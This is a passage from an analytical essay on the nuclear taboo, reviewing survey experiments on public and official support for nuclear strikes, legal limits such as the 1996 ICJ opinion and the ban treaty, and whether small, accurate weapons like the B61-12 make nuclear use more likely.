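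This result appears to favor the tradition account strongly, and it agrees with what Press, Sagan and Valentino had found twelve years earlier, but the first of the three conditions makes it less decisive. Nearly everybody already knows that killing civilians is wrong and that nuclear weapons kill a great many of them. A message that repeats this will change few minds, even if the belief is why many people oppose the strike. The thought that other countries might copy the United States is probably newer to most respondents. The experiment shows which arguments an opponent of nuclear use should make in a crisis, but it can't show how much of people's existing aversion is moral.

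It also narrows the disagreement with Carpenter and Montgomery. Their 46 per cent came from people who had thought about ethics but heard no counterarguments, so the effect might well shrink in a debate. But Carpenter and Montgomery asked people for their own view of right and wrong, and people may hold a view they have just stated more firmly than one they have read in a message.

### Six weapons compared

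*Too brutal for war* (Allison, Herzog and Sukin, 2026), the most informative recent experiment, asked respondents about a range of weapons. It surveyed 1,046 American adults in January 2023, through an online panel with quotas for age, sex and ethnicity. In the scenario, Japan is in a conflict with China and Russia over resources in the East China Sea, and the United States is considering a strike on a munitions factory. The researchers used a conjoint design, randomly varying each strike's target country, weapon, chance of success (65 or 95 per cent) and death toll ("some", "many" or "a massive amount of" people) to estimate the effect of each feature. Each respondent rated twenty strikes from 1 to 5 and picked the better one in each of ten pairs.

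The table gives the estimated effect of each change on approval, with the other features held constant.

| Change in the strike | Effect on approval (1–5 scale) |
|---|---|
| Conventional to cyber | +0.06 (not statistically significant) |
| Conventional to cluster munitions | −0.24 |
| Conventional to chemical | −0.73 |
| Conventional to biological | −0.76 |
| Conventional to nuclear | −0.91 |
| Chance of success from 65 to 95 per cent | +0.18 |
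| Deaths from "some" to "many" | −0.33 |
| Deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" | −0.57 |

Switching to a nuclear weapon reduced approval about five times as much as the better odds of success increased it. When respondents had to choose between a nuclear strike with a 95 per cent chance of success and a non-nuclear one with a 65 per cent chance, they chose the non-nuclear strike 76 per cent of the time.

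Allison and colleagues conclude that casualties matter most. When asked, 71.4 per cent of respondents called the number of casualties very important, and 57.6 per cent said the same of the weapon. But the estimates in the table suggest a stronger aversion to nuclear weapons, which concern about deaths and results alone can't explain. For a Russian target, the estimates add up to a predicted approval of 2.27 for a conventional strike that will kill a massive number of people and has the worse odds of success, and 2.11 for a nuclear strike that will kill only some people and has the better odds.

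Respondents may not have believed that the nuclear strike would kill only "some" people. Raising deaths from "some" to "a massive amount" cut approval of a conventional strike by 0.72 but of a nuclear one by only 0.30, probably because people expected a nuclear weapon to kill on a massive scale whatever the description said. If so, part of the 0.91 reflects an objection to the deaths they imagined rather than to the weapon itself. An exact number, like the 2,700 casualties in the Libyan scenario, makes it harder for respondents to imagine a higher toll. The researchers had reasons for avoiding one, though, including that the public would rarely learn an exact figure in advance.

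Fear of retaliation is the other rival explanation, and the adversaries in this experiment had nuclear weapons. The researchers asked whether China would respond with a significant counterattack. Expectations were high for every weapon, at 87.1 per cent for a conventional strike and 87.6 per cent for a chemical one, and respondents thought a biological strike more likely to provoke a response than a nuclear one. So the chance of retaliation can't explain how they ranked the weapons. But the researchers did not ask how bad the retaliation would be. A respondent might expect China to answer a conventional strike with conventional missiles and a nuclear strike with nuclear weapons, and that difference alone would be a good reason to avoid a nuclear strike.

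These Americans disliked nuclear strikes much more than those in the earlier experiments partly because they had other options and the target was a factory in another country's war, in which nobody had killed 10,000 American troops. The difference in odds was also smaller, since a 65 per cent chance is still better than even and the Libyan strike offered only 45 per cent. Allison and colleagues also mention the range of options, the nuclear-armed adversary and the lower stakes. Americans seem to have a real aversion to nuclear weapons as a category, but it weakens greatly when they have no tolerable alternative.

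### Russian opinion after the invasion

Michal Smetana and Michal Onderco ran a survey experiment on a representative sample of Russians and found that public approval of nuclear use against NATO had not changed significantly since before the February 2022 invasion of Ukraine, according to Peace Research Center Prague's *New Publication*. Many observers had feared that Russia's threats after the invasion would weaken the public's aversion to nuclear use, above all among Russians, who heard prominent people call for nuclear strikes.

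Smetana and Onderco suggest that Russians may have grown both more used to the idea of nuclear use and more afraid of NATO's response, with the two changes cancelling out. If so, moral restraint has weakened while fear has kept support stable, and support could rise if the fear passed. This is hard to check, because two opposite changes of equal size would leave the figure the same as no change at all.

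Russian respondents disapproved of a nuclear strike about equally in a conflict with Ukraine over Crimea and in one with NATO in the Baltics. Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, so a public that feared only retaliation should have been more willing to strike it. Perhaps respondents expected NATO to respond in either case. They might also have been guarded with pollsters in wartime, but it isn't obvious which answer would have felt safer, because their government makes nuclear threats while insisting that it is a responsible nuclear power.

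A much larger comparison is in progress. *Investigating the strength of the “nuclear taboo” after Russia’s invasion of Ukraine* (2026), a paper presented at a conference in June, reran selected experiments from before the invasion, with 13,200 respondents in all. Paired experiments in the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India test whether the results hold across countries. The abstract describes the method but gives no results. The results should show whether the Russian finding is typical and whether experiments from the 2010s still reflect people's attitudes.

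### Why ordinary polls find more aversion

UMass Amherst reports that 83 per cent of 1,500 Americans surveyed in the summer of 2025 said it should never be legal to launch another nuclear strike on an area populated by civilians. Ten years earlier, 60 per cent had approved of such a strike in the Iran scenario. Public opinion may have changed in between, but the gap between ordinary polls and experiments appears in other countries too. Benoît Pelopidas and Kjølv Egeland raised this gap as an objection to *Kettles of Hawks*, citing polls in France, Britain and the United States that found fairly strong opposition to nuclear use. In *Thinking about What People Think about Nuclear Weapons* (2023), they argue that different techniques reach different layers of opinion, each real in its own way.

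Battistelli and Farruggia (2025), in *Public Opinion Between Rearmament and Crisis of the Nuclear Taboo*, distinguish an opinion, which is a considered position on a general question, from an attitude, which is a more emotional readiness to act in a particular situation. On this view, both kinds of survey are accurate, because ordinary polls measure opinions and experiments that describe dead soldiers and a terrorist plot bring out attitudes.

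Their own poll was of the ordinary kind. In January 2025 they asked 802 Italians about nuclear weapons, and 81 per cent said that these were fundamentally different from conventional ones and always wrong to use. Only 10 per cent thought they were just more powerful and sometimes appropriate. The researchers then asked the 81 per cent for their reasons:

| Main reason for opposing nuclear use | Share of opponents |
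|---|---|
| Harm to civilians | 51% |
| Possible retaliation | 15% |
| Immoral in itself | 12% |
| Harm to the environment | 8% |
| Setting a precedent | 8% |
| Illegal | 6% |

These reasons suggest a simpler explanation for much of the gap. Half of the opponents object because nuclear weapons harm civilians. That objection no longer applies when an experiment says that nuclear and conventional strikes would kill the same number of civilians, and it has to be weighed against many other deaths when the alternative is losing 20,000 soldiers. A person could sincerely tell a pollster that nuclear use is always wrong because they were thinking of cases like Hiroshima, and then support a nuclear strike on a remote laboratory that would harm no more people than a conventional one. Only 18 per cent of the opponents, or about 15 per cent of all the Italians surveyed, gave a reason that would hold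 whatever the consequences.

The distinction between opinion and attitude is useful here, since anger and fear surely affect answers to the scenarios. But Battistelli and Farruggia did not test it by asking the same people both kinds of question. The scenarios also contain cues that have little to do with emotion. The headline in the Libyan scenario reported that the Joint Chiefs of Staff believed a nuclear air strike would double the chance of success, and some respondents may simply have deferred to them.

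Critics have also called scenarios with Iran, North Korea or terrorists "tough tests" of the taboo. Sagan and Valentino prefer "realistic tests", because these are the conditions in which a taboo would have to work. Their argument is better, at least for judging whether the taboo would prevent a strike, because a norm that people uphold only when nobody is tempted to break it prevents little.

Younger Italians were more likely to find nuclear use acceptable, as one would expect if the taboo fades with the memory of Hiroshima. In the American experiment, however, older people were more willing to accept it.

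### Do officials listen to the public?

Ordinary citizens do not order nuclear strikes, so their views matter to non-use mainly if officials share or respond to them. *Atomic Responsiveness* (Herzog et al., 2025) tests whether officials respond to public opinion, using British members of parliament and American and British government employees in policy roles. Participants read three scenarios in which the level of public support for a nuclear strike varied. Peace Research Center Prague's *Does public opinion shape elite preferences on nuclear weapon use?* gives the results by group.

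In the first scenario, Iran has used chemical weapons, and the participant's own country could respond with the first nuclear strike since 1945. Participants who read that the public favoured a strike were significantly more willing to endorse it, and more likely to think their leaders would order it. In the second, where North Korea has already used a nuclear weapon, public support influenced British government officials but had no significant effect on American officials or British parliamentarians. In the third, all the groups found an Indian nuclear threat against Pakistan more credible when the Indian public supported it.

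Herzog and his co-authors suggest that other considerations outweigh the taboo once someone has broken it. Officials may also have felt that a nuclear attack by North Korea left little choice about how to respond, whatever the polls showed.

The first result is some evidence against the idea that officials have internalised the taboo. In Bicchieri's terms, a moral norm should not depend on how many other people would excuse a breach, and for at least some of these officials it did. However, the result shows that support for a strike changed, not how high it was. A poll might raise the share of officials who endorse a strike from very few to slightly more, or from nearly half to most, and those findings would have very different implications for the taboo.

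Studies of other uses of force have found similar results. *Out of the Loop Again* cites experiments in which members of the Israeli parliament were more willing to use military force when the public favoured it, because they feared the political consequences of defying voters. Allison and colleagues cite two more studies. One found that seeing opinion data changed the views of senior politicians in Britain, and the other found that public resistance made military officers wary of recommending force.

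It is harder to tell how much officials' initial views differ from the public's. The senior Americans in Pauly's wargames were reluctant to use nuclear weapons even against opponents without them, while half or more of the public supported nuclear use in several experiments. However, the games were decades older than the experiments and used different scenarios. The 2025 American survey put the same questions to civilians and to serving or former members of the armed forces. The result on legality was 83 per cent in both groups. Their reasons differed somewhat. The military group was more likely to mention retaliation and damage to the norm of non-use, while civilians were more worried about mass starvation and the effects of fire and radiation. Military training may teach people to consider how nuclear use would harm their own side without changing how many oppose it.

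### Can a weak public norm refute a taboo among leaders?

An article in Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls the taboo illusory. It points out that people are supposed to refuse even to consider something taboo, yet majorities or near majorities in the United States, China, Britain, France and Israel would support nuclear use by their own government under some conditions. This counts against an absolute public taboo of the kind Müller describes, but it is compatible with the presumption that Müller and Wunderlich described and with Carpenter and Montgomery's taboo with exceptions, since both allow people to give way under enough pressure.

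Sagan and Valentino's survey results also don't undermine Tannenwald's strongest cases, which rest on what officials themselves believed. If McNamara and Rusk thought nuclear use was wrong, a poll in which most Americans disagreed would not show that they thought otherwise. The results are a bigger problem for her explanation of why Eisenhower and Nixon held back, because it depends on their expecting the public to condemn them. A president who read the results might stop expecting that. But leaders act on what they believe the public thinks, and for decades they saw ordinary polls and protest marches which suggested that people hated the bomb. They could have missed the public's willingness to go along with a strike because nobody had asked about it in the right way.

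Survey results are at least as much of a problem for Paul's account, because the tradition he describes depends on audiences penalising a country that uses nuclear weapons. The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, an interview about four survey experiments in the United States and India, reports that people supported nuclear use by an allied or partner country as much as use by their own. Americans backed a strike on Iran equally whether Israel or the United States carried it out. Support was lower when the country using the weapons was not an ally or partner. A government considering a strike could therefore hope for sympathy from the publics of its allies and partners, whose good opinion it most needs.

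These findings assume that people mean what they tell researchers, but respondents face no consequences for their answers to a hypothetical question. Sagan and Valentino think their survey is a "conservative test" because it can't recreate the urgency and emotion of 1945, which would make people more willing to use the bomb. Carpenter and Montgomery expect a real crisis to make people less willing, since lawyers, aid organisations and politicians would join the argument. Both are plausible, and the direction of the error probably depends on how the war is going. The same objection applies to respondents who say nuclear use is always wrong, so it gives no reason to trust the reassuring surveys over the alarming ones.

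The lack of consequences for a survey answer matters more with officials, because they might really have to advise on or make the decision. A member of parliament who endorses a strike in an anonymous survey risks neither a career nor a retaliatory attack. But this seems unlikely to explain the difference that Herzog and his co-authors found, since participants in every group risked equally little by answering. The experiment is better evidence that public support makes officials more willing to endorse a strike than of what any of them would finally do.

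Survey averages do not reliably predict a decision that one person may make. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports a series of experiments, begun in 2019, that varied the Iran scenario and examined political identity, gender and the desire to punish. It found no general human approach to nuclear weapons in war, because choices depended heavily on context and the individual. It warns against assuming that leaders would avoid nuclear use in a deep crisis.

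## What law adds: security assurances, the 1996 court opinion and the ban treaty

None of the nine nuclear-armed states is bound by a treaty that bans all use of nuclear weapons. Some have made narrower promises, usually with exceptions. Other governments have tried since 1961 to make non-use a legal rule, and the nuclear states' replies are evidence about why they refrain from using nuclear weapons.

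### Promises with exceptions

In resolution 1653, of 24 November 1961, the UN General Assembly declared for the first time that using nuclear weapons was illegal. The resolution made no exceptions, but it was not binding because the Assembly can only make recommendations. Fifty-five states voted in favour and 20 against, with 26 abstentions. The Soviet Union supported the resolution, while the United States, Britain and France opposed it.

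The nuclear states preferred to write their own negative security assurances, which are promises not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. In 1978 the United States gave such a pledge to non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and to states with a comparable commitment. The pledge excluded any state that attacked the United States or its allies while itself allied or associated with a nuclear power. Britain's pledge was similar. The Soviet pledge covered only states that had renounced nuclear weapons and had none on their territory, which left out West Germany and other hosts of American warheads. China had promised in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first against anyone.

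The five nuclear states that the NPT recognises gave new security assurances in April 1995, shortly before the treaty's members extended it indefinitely. The International Court of Justice (1996) summarised the terms in its advisory opinion on nuclear weapons. The five promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members, but all except China kept an exception for attacks made "in association or alliance with" a nuclear state. In resolution 984, the Security Council took note of these statements "with appreciation" but did not order the states to keep their promises. The five also promised to seek the Council's help for any non-nuclear state that suffered a nuclear attack or threat. Each of them can veto the Council's decisions, so this promise is worth little to a state attacked or threatened by one of the five.

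Non-nuclear states have long wanted firmer security assurances. The lack of assurances was one of the issues that prevented agreement at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's fourth review conference in 1990, according to *NPT Review Conference 2026* from MP-IDSA, an Indian defence institute.

Protocols to regional treaties come closer to binding law. The 1967 Treaty of Tlatelolco made Latin America a nuclear-weapon-free zone, and all five nuclear-weapon states ratified a protocol promising not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against its members. Most attached conditions. Britain and the United States said they might reconsider if a member committed aggression with a nuclear state's support, and the Soviet Union reserved a similar right. France said its promise did not limit its right of self-defence. The zone's members did not object. China and the Soviet Union also reserved a right to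 reconsider when they signed the equivalent protocol for the South Pacific. Britain, France and the United States did not sign that protocol until March 1996.

These exceptions make the limit complicated, and Schelling thought enemies would struggle to agree on complicated limits. Two governments can easily disagree about when a state is fighting "in association with" a nuclear power. Ukraine is a non-nuclear member of the NPT, but it fights with American and British weapons. In September 2024, Putin warned that he would treat an attack backed by a nuclear power as a joint attack, which closely resembles the exception Russia kept in 1995. That exception would have given him at least the start of a legal defence for a nuclear strike on Ukraine.

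It is hard to find a case where an assurance caused restraint. No American promise covered the enemies the United States fought in Korea and Vietnam. When Britain fought Argentina in 1982, Argentina was outside the NPT and had not ratified the Treaty of Tlatelolco, so Britain's promises did not cover it. The American promise did cover Iraq in 1991, because Iraq was an NPT member with no nuclear ally. That promise had no exception for chemical attacks, so the Bush administration's "calculated ambiguity" about a nuclear response to them was hard to reconcile with it. Neither Britain in 1982 nor the United States in 1991 used nuclear weapons, although a promise covered only Iraq.

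Iran is a more recent example. Since 2010 the United States has limited its assurance to NPT members that comply with their non-proliferation obligations, and the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency has found that Iran does not comply. The United States could therefore say that this assurance doesn't cover Iran, but Trump ruled out a nuclear strike anyway.

### The Budapest Memorandum

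When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads, although Moscow kept operational control of them. Ukraine agreed to give them up and joined the NPT in December 1994. In return, the United States, Britain and Russia signed the Budapest Memorandum, promising to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic coercion against it. They also promised not to use nuclear weapons against Ukraine, with the usual exception if it attacked in alliance with a nuclear state. The United States did not want a duty to defend Ukraine, so the English text offered "assurances" rather than "guarantees".

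Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and began a full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, breaking its promises to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force against it. Russia has made nuclear threats but has so far kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons, so the invasion is poor evidence that nuclear states will break a pledge of non-use. But because Russia's promises did not stop it from attacking, a government deciding whether to give up or forgo nuclear weapons has less reason to accept a similar document in exchange.

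### What the judges decided in 1996

Campaigners also wanted a court to rule on nuclear weapons. Peace and Health Blog's *Advisory opinion of the International Court of Justice on nuclear weapons* (2026) traces the case to the World Court Project, led by organisations of lawyers, doctors and peace activists. The General Assembly took up their question and asked the Court whether international law permitted the threat or use of nuclear weapons "in any circumstance". The United States argued that the question was vague and that an answer could undermine progress already made elsewhere. The Court answered on 8 July 1996, in an opinion that does not bind states.

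Some governments argued that they needed no permission to use nuclear weapons, because a sovereign state may do whatever no rule forbids. The International Court of Justice did not have to settle this, since none of the nuclear states that took part disputed that humanitarian law limited their freedom to use the weapons.

The judges first looked for a rule banning nuclear weapons as such. Opponents compared the weapons to poison and gas, as people had since 1945, and argued that the old bans on those weapons applied. The judges disagreed, because governments had always understood the bans to cover weapons whose main or only effect was to poison or asphyxiate. No treaty banned nuclear weapons in the way that separate treaties banned biological and chemical weapons. By eleven votes to three, the judges found no comprehensive prohibition in treaties or custom. They also agreed unanimously that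 no rule specifically authorised nuclear use.

The judges then applied the general law of war, which forbids armies to attack civilians, to use weapons whose effects cannot be confined to military targets, or to cause soldiers unnecessary suffering. Britain argued that a small nuclear weapon might kill few civilians if used against warships on the high seas, a case close to Schelling's example of the nuclear depth charge. The judges replied that no state had specified the circumstances that would justify such a strike, or shown that it would not escalate. They called nuclear use "scarcely reconcilable" with the law of war, but did not think they knew enough to say it would always break that law.

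The judges' main conclusion was that the threat or use of nuclear weapons "would generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. They could not decide whether it would be lawful in extreme self-defence, when the survival of a state was at stake. They split seven to seven on the paragraph of the opinion containing these findings, and the Court's president, Mohammed Bedjaoui, broke the tie in its favour.

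Despite the tie, ten of the fourteen judges probably thought that nuclear use was at least generally illegal. They were the seven who voted for the paragraph and three of the seven who voted against it. Those three had also rejected the finding that no comprehensive prohibition existed, so they presumably opposed the paragraph because it left open the case of extreme self-defence.

Like the taboo that Carpenter and Montgomery describe, the opinion allows exceptions, and it has the same weakness, since a wartime leader will decide for himself whether survival is at stake. The opinion also leaves unclear whose survival counts. In their reasoning the judges wrote of a state defending "its very survival", but their formal conclusion refers to "the very survival of a State", which a government could take to include an ally.

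### Why non-use did not count as customary law

International law includes custom as well as treaties. A practice becomes customary law when states follow it consistently because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. By 1996 states had gone fifty years without using nuclear weapons, and opponents of the weapons argued that this record reflected a belief that using them was illegal.

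Governments that defended nuclear deterrence said they had always reserved the right to use the weapons in self-defence. They argued that nobody had used them since 1945 because circumstances that might justify it "have fortunately not arisen". The International Court of Justice found that states were "profoundly divided" over whether this record reflected a shared belief that using the weapons was illegal, so it could not conclude that such a belief existed.

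The UN resolutions did not persuade the judges either, because many states had voted against them or abstained. The judges even saw resolution 1653 as evidence against a specific ban, because in it the General Assembly had applied the general rules of war to nuclear weapons. It would not have needed to do so if a rule against them already existed.

Like Tannenwald, the judges separated the non-use of nuclear weapons from the belief behind it. Their conclusion fits Paul's idea of a tradition better than the idea of a taboo that every nuclear state has internalised.

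It is weaker evidence against a taboo among particular leaders. *Opinio juris* is a belief about legal duty, and a president can think a nuclear strike monstrous without thinking it illegal. The governments in court also had a reason to deny any such duty. The judges held that threatening an illegal use of force is itself illegal, so a government that admitted all nuclear use was illegal would have undermined its own policy of deterrence.

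The claim that suitable circumstances had never arisen is also hard to reconcile with Korea and Vietnam, where American officials saw military uses for the weapons. The claim is more convincing if "circumstances" means a threat to a nuclear state's survival, which neither war posed. Read that way, it is consistent with both a taboo that allows an exception for survival and a tradition that states would abandon under enough pressure.

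The judges thought that a customary ban might be forming, but that many states' "still strong adherence" to deterrence was holding it back.

### The ban treaty

Supporters of a ban eventually negotiated their own treaty, the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW). They adopted it in July 2017, and it took effect in January 2021. According to the text in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* (2026), members promise "never under any circumstances" to develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons. They also may not help anyone do what the treaty prohibits or let another state station nuclear weapons on their territory. The treaty has no exception for a state's survival, and it does not allow reservations like those the nuclear states attached to the regional protocols.

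A member of the ban treaty can withdraw if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. A government would be most tempted to leave during a war, but a member that is at war when its notice runs out stays bound until the war ends. A nuclear-armed state can join before it disarms if it takes its weapons out of operation immediately and then destroys them under a verified plan with a deadline.

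No nuclear-armed state has joined the ban treaty, and as of March 2026 neither had any NATO member, Japan or South Korea. But Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Ban Treaty Crosses Majority Threshold* (2025) reported that more than half of the world's countries had signed or joined by September 2025. By the end of November 2026 the treaty had 75 members and 26 further signatories, according to allAfrica's *'Nuclear Weapons Do Not Make Us Safer'* (2026). It has grown more slowly than the other main treaties on weapons of mass destruction, falling behind them about three and a half years after opening for signature, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026).

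The United States, Britain and France said in 2017 that they would never join the ban treaty and that it would not contribute to customary law. Russia and China signed a similar statement with them in 2018. A state that openly objects while a custom is forming can usually avoid being bound by it. The five states' objections suggest that they took the possibility of such a custom seriously.

The treaty's first review conference met in New York from 30 November to 4 December 2026. Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban advances victim aid as powers remain outside* (2026) reports that members adopted a political declaration and nine decisions by consensus. They agreed to set up an international mechanism to help victims of nuclear use and testing, but put off creating a trust fund to pay for it.

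In the declaration, members rejected what they called "the fallacy of nuclear deterrence", as quoted in Jiji Press's *1st Nuke Ban Treaty Review Conference Closes with Joint Declaration* (2026). They described nuclear weapons as a threat to the security of every state and called on all other states to join. The Japanese disarmament campaigner Akira Kawasaki (2026) says in *核兵器の禁止から廃絶へ* that members also expressed alarm at rhetoric that makes the spread of nuclear weapons seem normal and at moves to deploy new types.

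The conference's president, Xolisa Mabhongo of South Africa, said it "defies credibility" that states could keep nuclear weapons forever and never use them. Small yearly risks add up over time, which supports his claim if the risk never falls to zero. But this does not show that the ban would reduce the risk. That depends on whether deterrence is a fallacy or one of the reasons nuclear weapons have not been used.

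### The older treaties in 2026

The NPT includes both nuclear and non-nuclear states, and its members found it much harder to agree. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Arms Control Association, 2026) reports that the conference ended on 22 May, after four weeks, without an outcome document. The president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the draft to the members because he saw no consensus. A major obstacle was a sentence stating that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons". According to diplomats, the United States insisted on it. Iran rejected it and objected that the drafters had dropped an earlier passage condemning the American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites.

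This was the third failure in a row. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, and in 2015 the United States blocked agreement over a proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction. Viet called a third failure "disastrous" for the NPT's authority. But the treaty remains in force, its members still expressed general support for it, and none of these disputes was about whether nuclear use is acceptable. The ban treaty's members could agree more easily because the states that would have to disarm did not take part.

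New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, capped each side at 1,550 deployed strategic warheads until it expired on 5 February 2026. General Assembly President Khalilur Rahman said the two countries had no binding limits on their strategic arsenals for the first time since 1972, allAfrica reports. The treaty limited the deployment of weapons but not their use, so its expiry removed no legal barrier to a strike. The expiry could still affect whether the weapons are used if a new build-up made either side fear for the survival of its forces.

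Woolf thinks nuclear states will have to rely more on informal norms while no arms control talks are under way. She proposes that they begin by reissuing their past statements about the dangers of unrestrained competition. One candidate is the statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The five NPT nuclear-weapon states reaffirmed it in 2022, in what the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) identifies as their last agreed joint statement. Within weeks, Russia invaded Ukraine and began making nuclear threats, so repeating the words would reassure few governments unless conduct changed too.

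### What law does if the nuclear states reject it

On the normative account, law records a moral judgement and helps to strengthen it. The Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* likewise argues that the ban can make nuclear weapons less legitimate, though it will not eliminate any by itself. Diplomats must defend their policies against the ban, and new officials may come to treat it as normal. The surveys only modestly support this effect, since legal arguments changed few minds and few opponents of nuclear use gave illegality as their main reason.

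On the rationalist account, law helps by making a limit common knowledge. When governments sign a treaty in public, each can see that the others recognise the same limit and can expect them to condemn anyone who violates it. This is why Schelling valued the test ban. The TPNW sets the kind of simple, all-or-nothing limit he favoured. It commits 75 states in advance to treat any nuclear use as illegal, which could increase the damage a strike would do to the attacker's reputation.

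The nuclear states' absence from the treaty weakens both effects. A nuclear state's restraint may depend on what it expects other nuclear states to do, and it learns nothing new about them from Mexico's promise not to use weapons Mexico does not have. Mexico could still condemn or penalise a user, but China and India, whose disapproval seems to have mattered most to Russia in 2022, are also outside the treaty. The normative account has difficulty explaining why a government that finds the use of nuclear weapons unthinkable would refuse to promise never to use them.

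Defenders of that account can answer that the TPNW bans possession and threats as well as use, so a government might sincerely oppose nuclear use but reject the treaty because it believes it needs the weapons to deter others. The five did agree that nuclear war must never be fought. Belief in deterrence is a good explanation for rejecting the TPNW, but it does not explain why the United States has also resisted a legal ban on first use alone, which would let it keep its weapons and retaliate with them. Among the five, only China now promises never to use nuclear weapons first in any circumstances.

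The better explanation is that the threat of first use is valuable even to a leader who, like Bush in 1990, does not intend to carry it out. A legal promise would have made it harder to keep Iraq afraid. This reasoning is rationalist, but it concerns only the threat, so it is consistent with any moral view Bush might have held about using nuclear weapons. Nuclear states' rejection of the ban is strong evidence that they want to keep their threats, but much weaker evidence about why they have never carried them out.

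Law might restrain a strike even if no nuclear state joins the TPNW. The United States, Britain and Russia told the International Court of Justice that the law of armed conflict applies to nuclear weapons. An American officer ordered to destroy a city could therefore challenge the order under rules his own government accepts.

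## What could end non-use: small accurate weapons and a first detonation

An officer would have much less reason to challenge an order to drop a very small nuclear bomb on a missile silo in a desert. The American B61-12 bomb makes such an order possible. According to Goddard and Larkin, it can explode with the force of 0.3, 1.5, 10 or 50 kilotons, and its guided tail may put half of the bombs within five metres of their targets. By comparison, a warhead on the Minuteman III, the main American land-based missile, has a yield of 300 kilotons, and half of these warheads would land within 120 to 200 metres of their targets.

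Accuracy can replace explosive power because the distance at which a blast reaches a given pressure grows only with the cube root of the yield. Cutting the yield from 300 kilotons to 0.3, a factor of 1,000, shortens that distance to a tenth. A bomb that lands ten times closer should then do roughly the same damage to its target, and the B61-12 lands 24 to 40 times closer. Armies have had small nuclear weapons since the 1950s, but the older ones were too inaccurate to replace large ones.

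In 2009 Keir Lieber and Daryl Press estimated that an American strike on China's missile silos would kill 3 to 4 million people if it used Minuteman missiles, but might kill as few as 700 if it used precise, low-yield weapons. The lower figure assumes that the weapons explode in the air, which reduces fallout. Lieber and Press argue in *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (2016) that Cold War strategists learned to associate nuclear weapons with stalemate and mass slaughter, and that neither association is still reliable.

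China now has far more silos to attack than the estimate of 700 deaths covered. Jan Lodal, a former Pentagon official, objected in *The Counterforce Fantasy* that it covered only 20 fixed silos, which the United States would supposedly have a better than 95 per cent chance of destroying completely. China has since built about 270 more in three new fields, which it was still developing in 2026 (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*). If the chance of destroying all 20 was exactly 95 per cent, and each attempt was independent, the same weapons would have only about a 50 per cent chance of destroying all 270 new ones.

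Philippe and Stepanov (2023), in *Radioactive Fallout and Potential Fatalities from Nuclear Attacks*, simulated an attack on the new fields for every day of 2021, with two 300-kiloton warheads exploding at ground level on each silo. In the simulations, fallout killed an average of 4.6 million people in China even when people took shelter, and almost 14 million on the worst day. Exploding the warheads slightly above the ground would roughly halve the fallout, but millions could still die. The estimate of 700 therefore depends on the bombs' low yield, not just on exploding them in the air. Philippe and Stepanov did not simulate 0.3-kiloton bombs, so their results do not refute that estimate.

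A low-yield attack on that scale would also be hard to carry out. The B61-12 is a free-fall bomb, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *B61 Thermonuclear Bomb*, so aircraft would have to carry hundreds of them deep into China. China might have time to launch its missiles first. Many other nuclear targets are in cities, according to an article in War on the Rocks, and even a small bomb would kill many people there.

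Not all new bombs are small. The planned B61-13, designed for hardened targets, has a maximum yield of 360 kilotons, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. A site as deep as Iran's Pickaxe Mountain might require a bomb about that powerful. The B61-12 could destroy some isolated targets with nearly no deaths, but a president may be most tempted to use nuclear weapons against other targets.

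### Do small weapons make nuclear use more likely?

The effect of small, accurate weapons depends on what has prevented nuclear use so far. Goddard and Larkin's predictions are as follows.

| What has prevented nuclear use | Expected effect of small, accurate weapons |
|---|---|
| The cost of retaliation | More use, because a nuclear exchange looks survivable |
| The credibility of threats | Continued restraint, because enemies are more likely to believe the threats |
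| Noncombatant immunity | More use, because a strike need not kill many civilians |
| Stigma on the weapon itself | Continued restraint, because a small nuclear weapon is still nuclear |
| Norm contestation | Open, because it depends on who wins the argument |

William Perry, a former American defence secretary, told the Senate in 2017 that he could never imagine recommending a nuclear first strike, because it would probably end civilisation. That reason would be weaker for a bomb that destroyed a single bunker, at least if the president expected an equally small reply. General James Cartwright, who had commanded American nuclear forces, asked himself that year whether precision made the weapons more usable, and answered, "It could be." In Powell's formula for resolve, with *w* and *s* both at 1, reducing the loss in a disaster from 99 to 9 raises the largest risk worth running from 2 to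 20 per cent.

Supporters of small weapons are more worried about an enemy who doubts that the United States would answer one small strike by destroying cities. The Heritage Foundation (2025) warns that rival leaders could think their advantage in low-yield regional weapons would let them win a war the United States is poorly equipped to fight. James Mattis, then defence secretary, argued in 2018 that the United States had to be able to "respond in kind".

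These arguments concern different factors of the same product, *p* × *C*. Suppose that an attacker sees a 2 per cent chance of a reply that would inflict a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 20. If the defender acquires small weapons, the attacker might see a 50 per cent chance of a reply that would inflict a loss of only 30. The expected loss falls to 15, and deterrence weakens even though the threat is much easier to believe. If the smaller reply would inflict a loss of 100, the expected loss rises to 50. Nobody has measured these quantities. The defender also keeps its large weapons, so the attacker should not assume that the small reply would be the last.

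A government that feared losing its missiles to very accurate weapons could also have a reason to launch them first. This is why Scott Sagan and others who want American targeting to comply with the law of war also want a promise not to strike first.

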